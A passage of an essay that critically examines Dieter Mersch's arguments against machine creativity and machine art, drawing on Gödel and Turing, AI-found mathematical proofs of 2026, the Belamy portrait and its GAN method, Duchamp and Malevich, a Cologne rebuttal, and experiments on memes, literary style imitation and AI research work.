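The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theorems. In *Contingent Computation* (2018), she argues that Gödel and Turing discovered indeterminacy inside computation, in formal procedures themselves. Mersch instead takes the incalculable to point to something beyond the machine, which people reach through imagination. Turing found this indeterminacy by asking what programs do when they run on programs, without appealing to bodies or inspiration.

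Fazi's argument fits the proofs better than Mersch's picture does. The program D has no contact with anything outside computation, yet no general method can predict its behaviour. But "indeterminacy" is a strong word for this, because each step D takes follows from its rules, and the proofs rule out only a single method that would predict the outcome for all programs. A program that searches forever for a number that does not exist may be unpredictable in this sense without being inventive. Fazi's argument removes a reason for placing creativity outside the machine, but it does not show that machines are creative.

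Fazi returned to the subject with Galloway and two other co-authors in *Digital Theory* (2025). *Digital Theory* describes constant appeals to embodiment as a dead end because they don't take the formal and rational side of the digital seriously enough. Fazi herself holds that the digital is already a form of thought. The criticism of embodiment applies rather well to the sentence in which Mersch finally declares AI improbable, but not to most of his 2019 argument, which takes formalism more seriously than most cultural theory does.

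### The proofs of late 2026

Events have since tested Mersch's claim about mathematical invention. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", a post from November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that on the 23rd of that month Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs written by their AI models of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture, which dates from the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, both definitions require about 2.4 quintillion products, but the determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications. The models proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of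 the number of rows. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post "VP ≠ VNP" that month. Aaronson reported that both proofs also come in versions for the proof checker Lean.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", published that month in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. Rotating ordinary space about an axis leaves the axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space likewise maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operation that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it,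 and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

None of this bears on incompleteness, because each result has a proof in a formal system and so is not one of the truths that the system cannot prove. In principle, a program that printed all possible proofs in order of length would eventually have reached both results, but it would have taken far too long to be practical. The models had to find a promising construction among a vast number of useless ones, and Mersch had reserved this kind of finding for a "poetics" outside all calculation.

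This conflicts quite directly with Mersch's 2020 text. *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* asserts that every form of mathematical proof requires creativity and that nobody can turn creativity into an algorithm. Mersch accepts that neural networks are in principle no more powerful than Turing machines, so he cannot deny that the new models are algorithms. Either an algorithm was creative or it proved two famous theorems without creativity, so he has to give up one of his two assertions.

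Mersch would probably give up the claim about proofs and rely instead on the leap between systems. His 2020 essay already contains the basis for this argument, comparing the machine to a fairy who may grant a wish but cannot tell anyone what to wish for. Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP in 1979. People also posed the problem about subspaces, built the proof checkers and wrote the mathematics from which the models learned. The models worked on questions mathematicians had already judged worth answering, and a proof checker certifies only whether an argument is correct, not whether it matters.

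That position is consistent, but it also applies to human mathematicians. Most of them spend their careers on questions that others have posed, in systems that others have built, and they learn from other people's proofs. If such work needs no creativity when a model does it, Mersch can hardly call it creative when a professor does. That leaves only rare cases like Cantor's. Evidence about such cases could still support him, but it could also count against him, for instance if a model introduced a concept that mathematicians then found indispensable for problems the concept was never designed to solve. No theorem of Gödel's or Turing's rules that out. Mersch could still deny that the model understood its own concept, but he would then be arguing, as Searle does, about whether machines understand rather than about what they can produce.

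## Why Mersch denies that machines make art, and the replies

Mersch denies that machines make art because he thinks art requires something that skill alone does not supply. This argument does not depend on Gödel or Turing, and he could accept every proof that a machine has found and still make it. His main example is *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred picture of a man in a dark coat and white collar. The French trio Obvious produced it with a program and printed a piece of the program's mathematics where a painter would sign. Christie's sold it in New York in 2018 for $432,500.

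### How the program made the portrait

The program was a generative adversarial network, a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. (The name Belamy is a pun on Goodfellow's, from the French *bel ami*.) The program consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either a generated picture or a real one and estimates the probability that the picture is real. In this case, the real pictures were 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century.

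At the start, the generator produces noise, and the discriminator might give it a 0.02 probability of being real. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the discriminator to separate real from generated pictures more reliably, and the generator to produce pictures that score higher. After many rounds, the generator produces faces instead of noise. Ideally, the discriminator ends up giving every picture a probability of 0.5, because it can no longer do better than guessing. The generator can then produce a new portrait from each new set of random numbers.

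In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, Mersch writes that both networks are "fed with the same stuff", and he calls the results composites and the method plagiarism. He is wrong about the generator, which never receives the old portraits. It changes only in response to the discriminator's scores, so it does not cut and paste. But Mersch is right that the training rewards resemblance to the collection. A picture that broke with six centuries of portraiture would get a low score, and the next adjustment would move the generator away from it.

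In 2017 the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues built a variant that rewards the generator when the discriminator accepts a picture as art but cannot assign it to any known style. Mersch would say this only adds "a formal negation" to a summary of the past, since the program still works from old styles and merely has to avoid them. Whether that is a serious objection depends on what he thinks art needs beyond being new.

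### From novelty to reflexivity

Novelty alone has very little value. If someone tosses a coin to colour each square of a 100-by-100 grid black or white, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible results, so the one that comes up will be new, but nobody will want to see it again. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden therefore required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new. Mersch replies that she merely explains her terms for novelty by one another and leaves open what makes an idea valuable. His complaint is fair, but his own first proposal is no clearer. He asks for a "radical difference", a notion he takes from Emmanuel Lévinas and Jacques Derrida, and he says it escapes every definition, so nobody could use it to assess a picture.

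Mersch also objects to the way programs use chance. He argues that the composer John Cage surrendered to an unforeseeable event, whereas a programmer manufactures chance with mathematical rules. Cage's practice does not support this contrast. He had composed by tossing coins, and in the late 1960s he had a computer simulate the tosses for *HPSCHD*, a piece for harpsichords and tapes.

Mersch is more persuasive about judgement. In the 1960s the computer artist Georg Nees let a drawing machine scatter lines and squares at random, but he interrupted it when the result became too chaotic. Mersch argues that the discriminator doesn't take over this role, because it sorts pictures without judging whether any of them is worth showing. Obvious made that decision, choosing from what Mersch counts as eleven possible portraits. *Kann KI Kunst?* discusses a more recent case, Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'Opéra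 Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney and which won a prize in Colorado in 2022. According to Allen, Mersch reports, the picture took at least 624 text prompts, and he then reworked it in Photoshop.

These cases count against the claim that the machine made the pictures alone. They are also a problem for Mersch, because if people prompt, choose and retouch, the pictures have human makers with an unusual tool. His argument about judgement supports the claim that the machine is not an artist, but not the claim that the pictures are not art.

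Mersch's argument that machines don't make art relies on aesthetic reflexivity, which means that a work of art also questions and changes what counts as art. In 2019 he wrote that art is always art about art, and that *every* act and artefact of art transforms the aesthetic itself. His example is Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* of 1915, which removes every figure from a picture but still hangs on the wall as a picture, so viewers have to ask what a picture is. He argues that programs can only be recursive, meaning that they apply their operations to their own earlier results. Reflexive thought, in contrast, attends at once to its object, to the act of thinking and to how it is thinking, and it can switch to a different way of thinking.

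### A urinal, an altarpiece and a second Black Square

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it "R. Mutt" and entered it as *Fountain* in a New York exhibition. The organisers had promised to show whatever members submitted, but they refused it. Hardly any object fits Mersch's criterion of reflexivity better, since people have argued ever since about whether choosing a thing can make it art. But a factory made the urinal, and others of the same model hung in washrooms, so the reflexivity came from Duchamp's choice and the dispute it started. In his 2025 book Mersch wants to judge machine-made pictures by the inner process that produces them. A critic who judged *Fountain* this way would study how the urinal was manufactured and overlook what made it reflexive.

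Kurt Schwitters's "i-drawings" raise the same problem. He chose a section of an existing image, then dated, titled and signed it. In the diploma thesis *Can AI do Dada?*, Verena Lercher asked how this differs from exhibiting the output of an adversarial network. If reflexivity is the test, Mersch cannot distinguish the two just by saying that a machine made one of the pictures.

*Belamy* is then a borderline case. Its makers invented a family tree for the sitter, signed the picture with a formula and adopted the motto "Creativity isn't just for humans". This makes a statement about authorship, though a thin one that also helped to sell the picture. Mersch praises the early avant-garde for provoking angry protests about what art is, and says that people merely call digital art exciting. That is no longer true. When Christie's announced an auction of only AI-generated works in early 2025, opponents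 demanded that it cancel the sale. Süddeutsche Zeitung (2025) noted that they were angry at the works' makers, whereas protests against art are usually about offensive content. Mersch could fairly reply that the protesters were defending artists' interests and that no picture in the sale had changed anyone's idea of what a picture is.

The criterion could also exclude much human art. A fifteenth-century painter who delivered a conventional altarpiece commissioned by a village questioned nothing about art, nor did most painters of Dutch still lifes. Malevich himself painted three more versions of the *Black Square*, and it is unclear what the fourth version changed. If Mersch means literally that every artefact transforms art, he has to exclude most of what hangs in museums. He could instead accept a slight shift in a tradition as enough, but then *Belamy* probably qualifies too.

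Mersch could instead say that reflexivity belongs to art as a practice and that single works share in it to different degrees. This is the most plausible version of his view, but a machine-made picture could also enter the practice through an artist who does something with it. By 2025 he wants a "strong" concept of art, and he groups machine-made pictures with design objects and with what the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno called hotel painting. Many of them do look like hotel painting, but people paint such pictures too, so the distinction is between ambitious art and decoration, not between people and machines.

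### The Cologne commentary

The most detailed reply came from a school that teaches artists to program. In *Kommentar*, Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn (2020) concede a good deal to Mersch. They do not dispute his description of the pictures he selected as "psychedelic kitsch". They write that the price of *Belamy* reveals more about the absurdity of the art market than about AI, and that none of their students wanted to make anything like it. They also see no reason to let machines judge the results.

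Trogemann and colleagues complain that Mersch picked examples from start-ups, advertising agencies and projects that Google supported, then condemned a whole field. In the English summary, they write that his narrow understanding of algorithms and art "throws the baby out with the bath water". They suggest reading his essay as if it were about a camera. It would then describe the inside of an apparatus in great detail to prove that the apparatus will never produce art. The comparison works well against his remarks on speed and mass production, which apply equally to photography. It works less well for the networks themselves, because a photographer points the camera at something in the world, while the generator behind *Belamy* learned only from older pictures.

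On algorithms, they deny that programs are merely recursive. A program uses its earlier results to determine its next steps, a computer spends much of its time on calculations about itself, and some programming languages let a program inspect and alter its own code. They grant that this differs from human reflection but still call it reflection. They also say that self-reference distinguishes the more powerful "µ-recursive" functions from the simpler "primitive recursive" ones, but the difference is actually that µ-recursion allows a search with no limit fixed in advance. Their case for machine reflection hardly answers Mersch, because he has in mind the kind of reflection that asks whether a task is worth doing, and a program's monitoring of its own memory does not involve that question.

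Their examples from art are a stronger objection to Mersch. For a forest project called *Jungle Memory*, the artist Andreas Greiner trained a network on thousands of his own photographs from the Hambach Forest in western Germany and Białowieża in Poland. A few weeks of intensive computing used almost as much energy as one person in Germany uses in a year. Greiner then changed the project. He and Paul Rohlfs dug up a small hornbeam in the Hambach Forest and planted it in a museum garden in Goslar, where it must grow for 80 years, to about 23 metres, to offset the carbon dioxide emitted in making the pictures. Greiner turned the work into a criticism of how it was produced, which makes it reflexive by any reasonable standard, including Mersch's.

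*Infinite Skulls* comes closer to the limit that interests Mersch. The painter Ronan Barrot had produced small oil paintings of skulls for years. Robbie Barrat, whose published code Obvious had adapted for *Belamy*, trained a network on 450 of them, and the two artists exhibited a selection of its output. Barrot had painted a large red X across skull number 81, probably the only one in the series. The commentators do not know why, and suspect that Barrot may not know either. The network had only the 450 pictures, in which such an X is a rare accident, while Barrot could draw on his life and culture. The X is another example of the singular case, which the artists here used statistics to make visible.

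But in both projects, human artists set the task and chose the results. The same is true of *1 the Road* (2017), which is nearer to machine authorship. Ross Goodwin fitted a car with a camera, a GPS receiver, a microphone and a clock, and drove from New York to New Orleans while a network trained on about 200 literary texts wrote the travelogue. The commentators admit that it is repetitive and sometimes incoherent. They never claim that the network was an artist, and they say that people should carry out the search for hidden obstacles in thought that Mersch expects of art. The two sides therefore agree about machines but disagree about whether artists can do serious work with them, and on that question the Cologne authors have the stronger argument.

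Mersch's introduction to his 2025 book does not mention the commentary, but his position has changed. In 2020 he said that only "the mandate of authorship" could guarantee the singular experience and historical meaning that distinguish art. He now warns that simply denying machines authorship or intention is too easy, and he concedes that all of these pictures require a human contribution. But from the first pages he still calls them "productions", never works of art, and so his wording assumes what the book is supposed to prove.

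Mersch also makes a new argument about *The Next Rembrandt* (2016), a portrait that a program derived from 346 paintings. He writes that another run would have produced a different face, so nothing about this one is compelling in the way we expect of art. But Rembrandt repeatedly reworked some of his own etching plates and printed them at different stages, and none of those prints is arbitrary just because other versions exist.

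Trogemann, one of the Cologne authors, has since come a little closer to Mersch. In *Kunst und KI* (2025), he doubts that generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney can establish a new category of artwork, but he holds that AI can produce images with reflexive properties. His example is a project on holiday photographs by the student Ting-Chun Liu, in which the generator mostly returned clichés of beaches and mountains but also made an image that shows the act of idealising. Mersch would ask who noticed this, since an image can be reflexive for its viewers without any reflection in the program, just as Duchamp's urinal can be reflexive for its viewers although it does not itself reflect.

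Martin (2023), in *Ein Streifzug durch die Abstraktionsebenen digitaler Formen*, an article in the philosophy journal *Trópos*, discusses a 2013 text in which Mersch argued that even learning, playful machines remain bound by their mathematical syntax. She replies that proving or refuting the creativity of machines should not be the main goal, and she examines "digital forms" instead. When somebody uploads a photograph, the platform attaches a hidden record of its size, place and date, and users add to that record with every later click. The photograph's digital form is therefore a joint product of code, programmers and users.

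A critic who followed Martin would examine more than the man in the white collar, and would include the borrowed code, the auction and the online collection that supplied the portraits. This would tell readers more about how *Belamy* came to exist than asking whether the program was creative. Martin agrees with Mersch on one point, since she holds that only users recognise, afterwards, that a program has found a new structure. But her method cannot determine whether the portrait is art, and she does not intend it to.

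### Jokes, borrowed styles and blind tests

Mersch argued in 2019 that formal logics cannot accommodate jokes or insights gained by joining apparently unrelated things. This may be true of logic, but language models rely on statistics instead. If Mersch means that no program can produce a good joke, experiments can test the claim.

Internet memes are a suitable case because they use a caption to join a familiar picture to an unrelated situation. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) had 50 people write captions alone, another 50 write them with a language model, and the model write them by itself. Online raters then scored the memes for humour, creativity and shareability. On average, the memes the model made by itself scored highest on all three. Among the best memes, however, people working alone made the funniest, and people working with the model made the most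 creative and shareable. A program can therefore be funnier than the average volunteer, which is enough to refute the strong reading of Mersch's claim, although the model was working in a format that people had invented and already found funny.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had trained writers and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the literary style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. The figures below are odds ratios for the expert readers, where 1 means no preference and a higher number means they preferred the AI passages.

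| What the experts judged | Model with instructions and examples | Model trained further on the author's complete works |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The experts clearly preferred the human writers at first, but they preferred the model after the researchers trained it on each author's books. Mersch can cite this as support, because the model excelled at continuing a style that somebody else created, which is what he says machines do. But he also says that such products are poor imitations whose quality keeps sinking, and the experts did not find them poor.

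More recent evidence bears on judgement. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

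This last weakness is close to what Mersch predicted, since he expected machines to produce a lot and fail at choosing. But it concerns office research rather than art, and it is a matter of degree. Models that scored 82 per cent were choosing well much of the time, the proofs of late 2026 did more than reuse ideas, and people overrate their own work too. Mersch's argument needs the stronger claim that evaluation *cannot* be calculated, which a low score in one month does not establish.

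Mersch would not accept most of these experiments as evidence about art. He wrote in 2020 that tests in which people guess whether a person or a program made something are "senseless", because their designers set out to fool people. That is too harsh, since such tests measure whether a program can match human work in a given format, which he makes claims about himself. But he is right that they cannot decide what is art. If somebody had placed *Fountain* beside another urinal of the same model, no visitor could have picked out the artwork. By the same reasoning, he cannot dismiss a picture for looking like kitsch.

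His criterion requires a different kind of evidence, about whether a work changed how artists and audiences think about art, and such a change takes time. The organisers in New York rejected *Fountain* in 1917, and 500 British art experts voted it the most influential work of modern art in a 2004 poll. Only eight years have passed since *Belamy*. If a program's work ever had such an effect, Mersch would have to call it art or add that the maker must also have *meant* to question art, and he has just warned readers against relying on intention.
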